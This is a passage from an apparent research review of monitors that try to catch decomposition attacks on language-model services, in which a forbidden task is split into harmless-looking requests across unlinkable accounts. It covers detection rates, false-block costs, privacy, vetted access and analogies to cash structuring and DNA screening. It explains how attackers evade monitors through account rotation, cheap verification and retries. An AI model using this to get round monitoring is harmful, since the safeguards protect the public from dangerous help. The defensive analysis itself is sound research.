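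The test also made detection easier by letting the system search all the other pieces of the task for each question, including pieces that a real attacker might not have asked about yet. When the first piece of a real attack arrives, the system has no earlier pieces to find.

*TwinGate* tests its system on requests in the order they arrive. The system uses two embedding models instead of having a language model read the retrieved requests, which makes it faster. One is an ordinary model that represents what a request means. The other is trained to place pieces of the same malicious task close together and benign requests farther away.

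If a new request means almost the same as an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it uses its trained model to find the closest earlier request and blocks the new one if the two are similar enough. Requiring three matches instead of one would reduce recall from 77% to 51% and let the attacker collect more answers before the first block. With one match, the first block in the attacks came at request 2.65 on average.

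TwinGate caught more than 76% of the malicious tasks and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. In simulated live attacks, it reduced the attacker's success rate from about 99% to 9%, or to 18% against an attacker who knew the trained model's exact weights. Failed attempts helped the defence because they stayed in memory, where later requests could be matched against them.

The rule about repeated requests causes problems when attackers and honest users ask the same question. An attacker can get an answer by repeating a question that an honest user has already had answered, and honest users are blocked if TwinGate has already blocked an attacker for asking the same thing. The main test couldn't measure this because repeated requests had been removed from the data. *TwinGate* predicts that the rule will reduce false blocks, since real traffic contains many harmless repeats. That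 seems right for common questions, but the rule doesn't help the system distinguish an attacker from an honest user who asks the same question.

The results of the three systems look comparable until one checks what they count.

| System | Attacks caught | Errors on benign traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 100 benign conversations per harmful one | 65.8% of attacks | 1.47% of benign conversations refused |
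| Liao and colleagues, five past requests | 58.5–76.5% of harmful test questions | 4.7–14.1% of flags were wrong |
| *TwinGate* | More than 76% of malicious tasks | Fewer than 0.2% of benign requests blocked |

TwinGate's false-block rate seems much lower than that of Brown and colleagues, but it is a rate per request. If each request had an independent 0.2% chance of a false block, about 2% of ten-request conversations would contain at least one. Liao and colleagues describe their method as a way to choose cases for review, not as a complete defence. Their figures depend on the mix of harmful and benign questions in their test, so they don't show how often an honest user would be blocked.

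### A million benign conversations

Real traffic probably contains far fewer attacks than one conversation in a hundred, which makes even a small false-block rate matter much more. At Brown and colleagues' rate of 1.47%, a monitor would wrongly block 14,700 of every million benign conversations, however few attacks there are.

The next table adds different numbers of attacks to those million conversations. It counts each attack once and assumes that the monitor still catches 65.8% of attacks.

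| Attacks | Attacks caught | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,580 | 14,700 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 658 | 14,700 | 4.3% |
| 100 | 66 | 14,700 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 7 | 14,700 | 0.04% |

These figures may be optimistic, because the monitor did worse in the test with more benign traffic. With 100 attacks, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.007%, less than 1/200 of its current value, for half the blocks to be correct. Even at the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's latest jailbreak classifiers, a million benign queries would produce 500 false blocks.

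The errors probably wouldn't be spread evenly either. People who ask about cooking will seldom match a suspicious cluster, while security engineers, chemists and biologists may match one often. With an average of 1.47%, most users could see almost no interruptions while a few professions are interrupted constantly.

A provider could send the flagged conversations to human reviewers instead of blocking them automatically. At five minutes each, 14,700 false alarms would take 1,225 hours to review. Unless the provider held back every flagged answer, the attacker would also have the answer before a reviewer saw it. Review may still be worthwhile for the most dangerous subjects, where one missed attack could do far more harm than thousands of delays, but it would be hard to justify for ordinary fraud or minor hacking.

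### What the provider has to store

A monitor can connect a new request to an old one only if the provider has kept some record of the old one. *TwinGate* estimates that a graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory can hold about 6 million past requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second. To cover more traffic, a provider can add processors or merge similar entries. Merging let TwinGate keep its performance with a memory a quarter the size of the total traffic, but performance fell sharply at a tenth. An attacker can still avoid detection by waiting until the earlier requests are no longer stored.

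The loss of privacy from storing conversations may matter more than the expense. People ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' secrets. Liao and colleagues warn that a searchable history across sessions raises problems of consent, retention, access and auditing. Some providers already store past chats to remember users' preferences, but a user who agrees to that has not necessarily agreed to let the provider search the same chats for signs of crime.

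The monitors expose different information. An account monitor must link requests from the same person, but it doesn't need other people's conversations. TwinGate needs no names or account numbers, but it compares each request with everyone else's. In rare cases, the monitor by Brown and colleagues has a language model read conversations from several accounts together. An honest user's conversation could then be used as evidence in a review because a stranger asked something similar. Liao and colleagues also point out that unrelated past requests can appear harmful when a system combines them.

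Storing less than the full text would reduce the exposure. TwinGate's memory holds embeddings and decisions, and an inventory like Magnet's could hold only a list of components. But a record that someone has obtained four of the five parts of a weapon is sensitive even without the conversations themselves. If the provider has deleted those conversations, the user has no good way to show that the record is wrong.

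## What no monitor can tell when accounts cannot be linked

An account monitor such as *Magnet* can combine the pieces of an attack only if the attacker stays on one account. A monitor that searches everyone's traffic avoids this restriction, but it must infer from the requests which ones belong together. Sun and colleagues studied how well any monitor could do this when the attacker uses identities that the provider can't connect. They proved limits on an ideal monitor, then tested ten policies, from no defence to one with perfect knowledge of what the user asks for in each request.

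### What the argument assumes

The argument has five premises:

1. The model refuses the whole task, but the provider should permit each piece when judging it alone.
2. Honest users ask for the same pieces, and the answers they get would serve an attacker equally well.
3. Before releasing an answer, the provider can use the text of every request so far, along with everything its records show about which requests belong together. Those records can include accounts, timing, routing and other metadata.
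4. The attacker can send a request through an identity that those records don't connect to any earlier one.
5. The attacker combines the answers somewhere the provider can't see.

The model's other assumptions favor the provider. The ideal monitor has unlimited memory and computing power, and it can know exactly which piece each request asks for. It can also ignore any of these advantages, so no monitor working from the same records can do anything that the ideal monitor can't.

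The provider can see linkable groups but not access coalitions. Three friends with separate accounts who share what they learn are one coalition but three linkable groups. One linkable group can also contain several coalitions. Anthropic found a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests from companies copying Claude with those of unrelated customers. If a provider linked all those accounts, it would be grouping people who had nothing to do with each other.

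### The same records in two worlds

Suppose a forbidden task needs pieces A, B and C, and three accounts with no visible connection ask for one piece each. The accounts could belong to one attacker, who puts the answers together, or to three strangers who never meet. Everything the provider can see is the same in both cases, including the wording, order and timing.

Any monitor acts the same way in both worlds. It receives the same first request, so it makes the same decision. If it uses random numbers, we can give it the same ones in each world. The history before the second request is then also the same, so the second decision is the same, and so is every later one. If the monitor releases all three answers, the attacker completes the task in one world and nobody does in the other. If it blocks C, it stops an attack in one world and turns away an innocent person in the other. A provider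 that blocks every request prevents the attack if there is one, but it still can't tell which world it is in.

A better classifier can't tell the two worlds apart, because it would read the same text in both. Sun and colleagues prove this for anything the provider can compute from the requests, including embeddings, summaries, suspicion scores, the model's internal activations and draft answers. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard result from information theory that processing data can't add information beyond what the data already contained. A better classifier would still be useful for recognising that someone is asking for piece C rather than something unrelated. But the ideal monitor can already do that perfectly, and it still lacks information about what happens to the answer after the user receives it.

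A provider that checks draft answers could remove part of an answer before releasing it. That would give the attacker less, but it would also give less to an honest user who asked the same question.

### The price of stopping an attack

The two possible worlds may not be equally likely, so a monitor could still block the requests that seem more typical of attackers. To quantify what a provider must give up for protection, Sun and colleagues make the stronger assumption that each request for a given piece is equally likely to be the attacker's, whatever the provider has seen.

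Suppose ten honest users and one attacker ask for piece A. If the monitor has a 30% chance of blocking the attacker's request, it must also block three of the ten honest requests on average. To be certain of stopping the attacker, it must block all ten. If the attacker also needs pieces B and C, which 20 and 50 honest users want, the provider should block A, because that stops the attack while affecting the fewest honest users.

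When the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, the best any monitor can achieve is

attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

where *B* is the expected number of honest requests it blocks and *D* is the number it must block to stop every task. To find *D*, we take the piece of each task that the fewest honest users want and add up those users' requests.

The monitor can reach this limit by making one random choice for all the tasks. With probability *B*/*D* it blocks every request for the cheapest piece of every task, and otherwise it blocks nothing. Separate random choices would protect less against someone attempting several tasks. If the monitor stops each of two tasks half the time, at least one gets through 75% of the time with separate choices, compared with 50% with a shared choice.

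The dataset has 91 tasks and 11,393 matched controls, which are honest requests for the same pieces. Each piece has between 10 and 53 controls. Stopping every task would mean blocking *D* = 1,998 controls, or 17.5% of the total. If a provider blocks only 1% of the controls, or about 114, attack success is 1 − 114/1,998, or about 94%. A provider could stop a quarter of the tasks by blocking only 2.2% of the controls if it chose the tasks that require blocking the fewest.

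More honest traffic doesn't change these percentages if demand for every piece grows equally. Stopping half the tasks means blocking 5.8% of the matched controls, which is 656 requests in this dataset and 20,992 in one 32 times as large. Overlap between tasks lowers the percentages, because blocking a shared piece can stop more than one task. When the researchers made 80% of the pieces shared, stopping every task meant blocking 13.4% of the controls instead of 17.5%.

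### Regular customers and repeated attempts

The 17.5% figure applies when honest users and the attacker all use new accounts that the provider has no reason to recognise. At the other extreme, all the honest requests for a piece come from one stable account, perhaps belonging to a company whose developers need the same function every week.

The monitor can then choose one piece of each task and block the first request for it from any unfamiliar account. The company loses one request per task and gets its answers from then on, while an attacker with a new account and only one attempt never gets that piece. With 91 tasks, this blocks 91 of the 11,393 honest requests, or 0.8%, and stops every attack. The requests are worded the same as in the 17.5% case, so the drop from 17.5% to 0.8% comes entirely from recognising regular customers.

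Real traffic probably falls between the two extremes. Sun and colleagues tried 800 random ways of distributing the honest requests among accounts, again with a 1% limit. The median attack success was 80%, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 36% to 91%. Public data can't establish which distribution is closest to a real service, because they don't reliably show which accounts belong together or who shares answers.

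Repeated attempts remove most of the advantage. Even in the best case, with regular customers and a 1% limit, attack success rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. The monitor has to block every attempt to keep a piece from the attacker. Honest users also retry after a refusal, so each honest user the monitor keeps refusing uses up more of the provider's limit.

These figures depend on counting every blocked request. If the provider instead counts each honest user once, and only if all their attempts fail, the ideal monitor does just as well against sixteen attempts as against one. This seems fair, since a user who tries five times and gets nothing has lost only one answer.

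A monitor that makes a fresh random decision on each attempt also lets attackers improve their odds by retrying, whichever way the provider counts. Suppose it releases each of three pieces with a 50% chance per attempt. An attacker who makes one attempt at each piece gets all three 12.5% of the time, and one who makes five attempts at each gets them 91% of the time. With more attempts, the chance of success approaches 100% unless the monitor always refuses the attacker at least one piece. The provider would then also have to refuse that piece to every honest user it can't distinguish from the attacker.

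The attacker also learns more from each decision than the provider does, because the attacker finds out whether a request got through but the provider doesn't find out whether a block was justified. In simulations, attack software that learned only from these decisions had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for software that didn't adapt.

### Ten policies and an oracle

In their experiments, Sun and colleagues capped false blocks at 1% of matched controls and 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated requests. They tested ten policies: no defence, two classifiers that read only the current request, six monitors with memory, and an "exact ledger" that always identifies the piece a request asks for. The clustering monitor is adapted from the one by Brown and colleagues, and the cumulative judge is based on the sequential monitor by Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues.

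The researchers chose each monitor's settings on one set of tasks, then tested it on other, similar tasks and on new families of tasks. The table gives percentages for attackers who had one attempt at each piece.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded, similar tasks | Matched controls blocked, similar tasks | Attacks that succeeded, new families | Matched controls blocked, new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
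| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6 | 1.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Clustering monitor | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Cumulative judge | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
| Judge with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| Judge reading neutral summaries | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Monitor matching requests to known pieces | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
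| Exact ledger, shared by all users | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |
| Oracle that sees who combines the answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No policy both stayed within the limits and reliably stopped attacks. On the similar tasks, the cumulative judge was the best policy within the limits, but 97.6% of attacks still succeeded against it. On the new families, it stopped nearly all attacks, but only by refusing almost two thirds of the honest requests. Poorly chosen settings explain only part of this. When the researchers chose new settings using the new families themselves, the lowest attack success rate was 96.3% with a 1% limit on matched controls and 60.3% with a 10% limit.

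The second limit, on unrelated requests, also matters because some TwinGate settings met the limit on matched controls but blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic.

The results for the real monitors are weak evidence of how well the best available monitors would do, because all the language model judges used the same small model, with 2 billion parameters, and read only short extracts of the requests. The researchers had planned to use a 35-billion-parameter model but decided it would cost too much. A larger model would probably recognise the pieces better.

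The exact ledger is more informative because it tracks the pieces without error. With one shared record for everyone, it stops every attack but blocks over 22% of the matched controls, because it adds strangers' requests together. Blocking about 17% of those controls would have been enough to stop every attack, but only with hindsight, since the ledger must rule on each request before later ones arrive. With a separate record for each linkable group, it blocks no honest user, but every attack through unconnected accounts succeeds.

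The oracle keeps a separate record for each access coalition and blocks only the request that would complete the attacker's set. It stops every attack without blocking anyone else. Nobody could build it from the provider's own records, so it isn't a proposed defence. It identifies the pieces no better than the exact ledger does, so its advantage comes entirely from information about whose answers to add together.

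The real monitors did worse when attackers could make repeated attempts. In the test on new families with the most honest requests, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks through on the first attempt and all of them by the second. In a more favourable test, the monitor that matches requests to known pieces stopped every attack on the first attempt while staying within both limits, but about 99% succeeded with a second attempt. The monitor's stored examples included the original attack requests, so it may have recognised their wording more than their function.

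The experiment can't show whether real attackers are as hard to pick out as the theory assumes, because rotating the attacker's role among the requests for each piece builds that assumption into the test. The rotation does make the comparison fair if the assumption holds.

### How cheap and separate new identities are

An attacker needs several identities that the provider can't connect. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that the average price of a text-message verification for a fake account over a year was $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan. The tasks in the experiment need about four pieces each, so a separate verification for every piece would cost about $1 at the US price and $20 at the Japanese price. These prices are for social media and commercial platforms, so verification for AI services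 could cost more, and providers can check more than a phone number. Still, the price of phone verification is unlikely to stop anyone who seriously wants to complete a harmful task.

Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June, about 63,000 a day. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so enforcement also affects people who did nothing wrong. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so it doesn't show how many of the accounts belonged to attackers or how many banned users came back.

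It's harder to judge whether new accounts are unconnected. Anthropic linked the roughly 24,000 accounts in the February copying campaigns, but those accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each. A decomposition attack that needs only four answers leaves far less evidence for linking accounts. The assumption that accounts cannot be linked therefore seems more realistic for a small, careful attack than for a large operation.

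### Who else wants the pieces

The model also assumes that no honest user or group collects every piece of a forbidden task. This is doubtful in computer security, where a company testing its own systems may need everything an attacker would. The oracle would block that company's last request because it tracks who receives the answers but not whether they have permission to use them. The oracle's score is perfect only because the model excludes such customers, so the model understates how hard the provider's job is.

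The data may make attacks look harder to stop than they are. The number of honest requests a monitor must block to stop an attack depends on how many honest users want the least popular piece. Suppose a task needs three pieces, which 1,000, 1,000 and 2 honest users want. Blocking the third piece stops the attack and affects only 2 of 2,002 honest requests, or 0.1%. Sun and colleagues kept only tasks in which every piece had at least ten matched controls, and the number of controls reflects how many rewritten requests passed their tests, not how many people want each piece. So 17.5% isn't an estimate for any real service. The result is most serious for tasks made entirely of pieces that many people need.

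In one simulated mix, only 0.061% of benign requests asked for one of the needed pieces, so the exact ledger wrongly blocked about 0.016% of benign traffic. That is below the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's latest jailbreak classifiers, but the ledger still refused about a quarter of the honest requests for those pieces. A provider might accept that to prevent a catastrophe, but probably not to prevent ordinary fraud. A real service would also have to protect against many more tasks than this simulation included, which would affect a larger share of its users.

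### Beyond programming and beyond the requests

All the tasks are synthetic programming exercises, and the answers came from DeepSeek's models in July 2026. In other fields, the pieces may be harder to separate, and an attacker may need skill or equipment as well as answers. The percentages therefore depend on the field, though the two-worlds argument applies in any field.

The proofs cover only what the provider can work out from the requests and its own records, but sometimes it has other evidence. *Magnet* describes a benchmark, MOSAIC-Bench, in which a series of ordinary-looking engineering tickets leads coding agents to build a security flaw into a program. All the pieces end up in one codebase, so a provider that reviews the code can see that they were combined. It can still misjudge the result, as AI reviewers did when they approved roughly a quarter of the flawed changes. Evidence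 about a user's identity or permission would also fall outside the proofs.

### Why Brown and colleagues could still catch attacks

In their 2026 test of online monitoring, Brown and colleagues caught 65.8% of attacks spread across accounts while refusing 1.47% of benign conversations. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Sun and colleagues, which seem to contradict them, because the two studies count false blocks differently and make different assumptions about the attacker.

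Brown and colleagues' rate covers all benign conversations, which were mostly ordinary coding and web tasks. Suppose 1% of those conversations asked for something an attack needs. A monitor could block all of them, plus another 0.47% of conversations, and have a false-block rate of 1.47%. By Sun and colleagues' measure, which counts only the matched controls, its false-block rate would be 100%. This case is extreme, but it shows that we can't infer from Brown and colleagues' rate how a monitor treats honest users who need the same help as an attacker.

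Brown and colleagues' policy forbade exploiting security flaws, and their attack software presented such work to the agents as routine engineering. Some of those exchanges may have violated the policy on their own, in which case a better monitor could have caught them. Sun and colleagues' definition excludes such exchanges, so their proofs don't rule out catching them.

Their results for the clustering monitor don't refute the original either, because the adapted version used a different, small judge and was given only requests, while the original reads the agent's whole context.

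The most important difference is that Brown and colleagues designed their monitor around the idea that the parts of an attack inherit subtle similarities from its goal. If honest users' requests don't show the same pattern, some requests for a given piece are more likely than others to be the attacker's, and a monitor can do better than Sun and colleagues' formula allows. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor needs enough repeated, related evidence, and that an attacker who works hard to disguise the requests can still hide some of it.

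Their own testers left plenty of evidence, making more than 100,000 attacks from 1,159 user IDs. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Someone who needs four ordinary answers only once may never produce enough related activity for the monitor to flag the requests.

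## Controls on identity, authorisation and use

If a provider can't tell from the requests who is combining the answers, it can look for evidence elsewhere or limit what anyone can do with an answer. Sun and colleagues list options including verified identity, payment, reputation, permission for particular systems, restricted tools and sandboxes (closed environments where code runs without affecting anything outside). They didn't test any of these, and they warn that the measures make access harder and that attackers can try to evade them.

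### Proving who is behind an account

Identity checks reduce the number of unconnected accounts an attacker can get. Someone who needs four accounts may be able to buy four phone verifications for a few dollars. If the provider checks government identity documents, the attacker needs four real people willing to lend their names, or four good forgeries. If the provider also allows only one account per person, an attacker working alone has to request every piece of the task from the same account, where a monitor can assess the requests together.

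In April 2025, OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that wanted its newest models. Forrester expected developers to need photo ID from permitted countries, with each developer tied to one organisation (*OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*). An analyst in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) pointed out that the check verifies organisations, not users. A company with a thousand employees is therefore one verified customer, although many of those employees never share answers with each other. Pooling the company's requests could make them look dangerous as a set, even if no employee has all the answers.

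Identity checks also don't stop several verified people from working together. The core operators of the fake job scheme that OpenAI reported in June 2025 had already recruited helpers.

### How the vetted programmes work

OpenAI and Anthropic now relax some safeguards for customers who prove more about themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, has three tiers.

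| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

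Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access must also give evidence of professional standing, such as an accreditation, and declare that they do background checks and control outgoing network traffic. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. It normally requires everyone in the programme to let it retain their data. It forbids extortion and denial-of-service attacks in every tier.

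OpenAI started its cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue tier and a more permissive Red tier. Individual members must have a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that verification includes a government ID check. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but they need Red access to get fewer from the stronger Astra. Organisations need separate approval for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model and can use it only from approved network addresses.

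The security key and the ID check address different problems. The key makes an account harder to steal, which matters because some attackers have used other customers' credentials to reach Claude. OpenAI checks which model of key someone registers, but that alone wouldn't reveal that one person controlled two accounts.

The biology programmes rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits access to organisations whose research purpose fits their institutional mission. They must have controls against misuse by insiders, name someone to oversee access, and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reported that OpenAI also required users of GPT-Rosalind, a more specialised biology model, to do research with a clear public benefit and to access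 the model from secure, managed environments.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a similar biology programme for Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government.

Giving the employer some responsibility makes sense for decomposition attacks, because an employer may know which staff work together and what they do with the answers. The provider can't learn either of these things from the requests. However, much of the burden falls on the employer, and a small laboratory may have nobody to do the job.

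### What vetting changes for a split task

Vetted access programmes limit sensitive answers to approved users, so they do not stop an attacker whose decomposition attack needs only answers that anyone can get.

Vetting could still help indirectly, by reducing the number of honest users a provider turns away when it restricts a piece. Suppose 50 honest users want piece B and 45 of them have verified accounts. If the provider refuses B only to unverified users, it turns away five honest users instead of 50. New accounts then help the attacker only if they are verified. This resembles the regular-customer case in Sun and colleagues' calculations.

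The benefit of verification depends on who wants B. If those users are mostly students and hobbyists, few of them will have applied for verification, and restricting B will deny it to nearly as many legitimate users as it would without verification. The provider also has to know that B is worth restricting.

A dishonest person who passes the checks gains more than an ordinary user would. Verification can also fail without dishonesty. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It doesn't say how many accounts this affected. Neither company's description of its programme includes figures on false applications or on how much misuse the checks prevent, so the case for the checks rests mainly on reasoning.

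### Permission for a particular system

A verified security tester can still attack a company that hasn't agreed to be tested. The operators in the 2025 espionage campaign lied about having their targets' permission. Anthropic now asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Because these teams belong to identifiable organisations, this requirement may deter lying, but Claude still can't verify the owner's consent when it receives a request.

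Scoped authorisation would limit the model's tools to named systems. For example, a website's owner could prove control of the site by placing a code on it, and the model's testing tool would connect only to that site. This protects against misuse only while the model does the work inside the restricted tool. If the model gives the user attack code, the user can run it anywhere.

A provider can also restrict who receives the model's output. Anthropic requires separate approval for security firms that want to use the programme for clients. In what it calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. A client trying to collect the pieces of a harmful task would have to request each one from the staff, who could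 ask what it was for. The firm has to pay for the staff's time, and clients get slower answers.

Another option is to allow one step of a job and restrict the next. Fable 5.1 can look for software flaws, but Anthropic's safeguards send requests for exploit code to its less capable Opus models. This change, together with other refinements, cut interruptions per session in Anthropic's coding tool by about 60%. It lets defenders find and fix more flaws, but an attacker can also use the location of a flaw as one piece of a larger task.

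Some restrictions don't require judging the user's intent. To make distillation harder, Anthropic no longer lets new API accounts edit Claude's earlier context while keeping the record of its thinking. Existing accounts are exempt for now, so the restriction applies first to the accounts Anthropic knows least about. Anthropic expects it to affect the software of a small number of customers once it applies to all accounts.

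### What providers can tell each other

An attacker can send each piece to a different company. Even an attacker who uses only one company can move to another after a ban.

Companies already share some information about attackers, including the published patterns that helped OpenAI recognise the fake job applicants. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

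Sharing information between companies works best after one of them has identified an attacker, because it can then pass on account details or payment information. If an attacker carefully splits a task across several companies' systems, each company may see only a permitted request and have nothing to report. The companies could connect the requests only by sharing information about ordinary use, which would make monitoring much more intrusive and raise concerns about competition between them.

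Banks have a clearer legal basis than AI companies for sharing their suspicions with each other. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects US financial institutions from liability when they follow its rules for sharing information about suspected money laundering or terrorism. A similar protection for AI companies would make it easier for them to share their suspicions, but it wouldn't help them detect suspicious activity.

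### Splitting a cash deposit

The US Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Some customers avoided the report by making several smaller deposits, and in 1986 Congress made this a crime, known as structuring. Three deposits of $4,000 are each lawful, but making them to avoid the report is an offence, even if the customer earned the money honestly.

The rules also require a bank to treat several cash deposits in one day as a single deposit if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person. If two friends each deposit $6,000 for a third, a bank that knows this must count $12,000. The rule therefore groups deposits by the person who benefits, which is close to the idea of an access coalition, but it still depends on what the bank knows. Banks must also report suspicious patterns, and all these reports go to one bureau of the US Treasury.

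Enforcement affected many people who weren't hiding a crime, even with a clear threshold and a central register. A shopkeeper whose insurance covers only $10,000 in cash has an ordinary reason to keep deposits just below that amount. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in 2017 that about 91% of the structuring cases it sampled involved legally obtained money. In 2019 Congress restricted the IRS's power to seize money for structuring alone.

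Money is also easier to add up than knowledge. Any $4,000 deposit brings the total $4,000 closer to the reporting threshold, but there is no number of chemistry answers at which a reporting duty could sensibly begin. A law against splitting requests would need another trigger, which could be the use of false identities to get around a provider's restrictions. A prosecutor could prove that without deciding which answers were dangerous together.

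### Dividing an order for DNA

Screening synthetic DNA is a check at the point where an attacker needs materials. When a laboratory orders DNA, the supplier compares the sequence with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. The check is the same whether the customer got advice from a chatbot, an open model or a textbook.

US screening guidance began as voluntary advice in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Later rules tied screening to federal funding but let suppliers certify their own compliance. In its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised this self-certification for permitting dangerous gaps. In a test that Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus.

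The White House issued new rules on buying synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order above a minimum length, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and the suppliers. Laboratory machines that print DNA must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

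Split orders remain a problem in nucleic acid synthesis screening. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists an earlier requirement that suppliers look for dangerous sequences across pieces ordered by "the same customer", together or over time. This check resembles account monitoring and fails in the same way when the customer uses several suppliers. *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis* treats detecting orders split across suppliers as a separate research question.

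Under the new rules, screeners and suppliers report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. The authorities can then see orders from multiple suppliers, but only those that already look suspicious. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), 王 reported Esvelt's warning that a buyer could still divide a dangerous sequence among suppliers. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only new DNA-printing machines and that there are other ways to modify DNA.

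The rules also don't cover privately funded buyers. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to them, and major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt US requirements to sell in the US.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If one supplier in ten missed a dangerous order, someone who tried five suppliers at random would have about a 41% chance of getting it past at least one. But any supplier that caught the order could report the buyer's verified identity to the authorities. This makes repeated attempts much riskier than with a chatbot,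 where a blocked user may lose only an account.

### The mosaic theory

The US government has used a similar argument to justify keeping information secret. Under the mosaic theory, an agency can refuse a request for information that is harmless on its own if an adversary could combine it with other facts to discover a secret.

David Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, accepts the basic idea that individually harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined, but objects that agencies have used it in ways that nobody can disprove and that invite abuse. Almost any fact could be part of some secret, and a judge who doesn't know the other facts has little basis for rejecting an agency's claim. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US government used this argument to withhold the names of detainees, and a federal appeals court accepted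 it in 2003. Pozen argues that judges should examine such claims more closely.

A model provider could refuse almost any request on the grounds that the answer might be one piece of a harmful task. Anthropic's early biology restrictions show how far a provider may go when it is unsure what is dangerous. To justify restricting a piece, a provider should at least be able to name the harmful task, identify the other pieces it needs and explain why an attacker couldn't easily get this one elsewhere. The provider might have to give those reasons to an independent reviewer in confidence, because publishing them could help attackers.

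Unlike a model provider, an agency knows the secret it is protecting. A person the agency refuses can also go to court. Users of a model usually have no comparable right, although a provider that refuses too much will lose customers.

| Field | What counts as the whole | Who can see across the pieces | What the law adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reporting | A total above $10,000 | The bank, and the Treasury through reports | Splitting is a crime | It can punish people with honest money |
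| DNA screening | A listed dangerous sequence | Each supplier, and federal authorities for flagged orders | Duties tied to federal funding | Unflagged pieces can go to different suppliers |
| Government secrecy | A secret the agency knows | The agency that holds the information | Courts can review a refusal | The argument can cover almost any fact |
| Language models | Usually no complete definition | Each provider, for its own traffic | Few duties specific to split requests | Honest and harmful sets can look the same |

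### Honest users without credentials

Some people who need sensitive help won't qualify for it. Independent security researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access but not its higher tiers. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access only if its business registration is at least a year old. OpenAI rejects applicants under 18 for Daybreak and doesn't offer the programme in every region. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it.

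Restrictions have already hindered biologists. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reported in August 2026 that Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional research or drug development because it passed too much of that work to another model. Access programmes can become less restrictive over time. GPT-Rosalind launched in April 2026 for US customers only, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that eligible organisations worldwide have had access since September.

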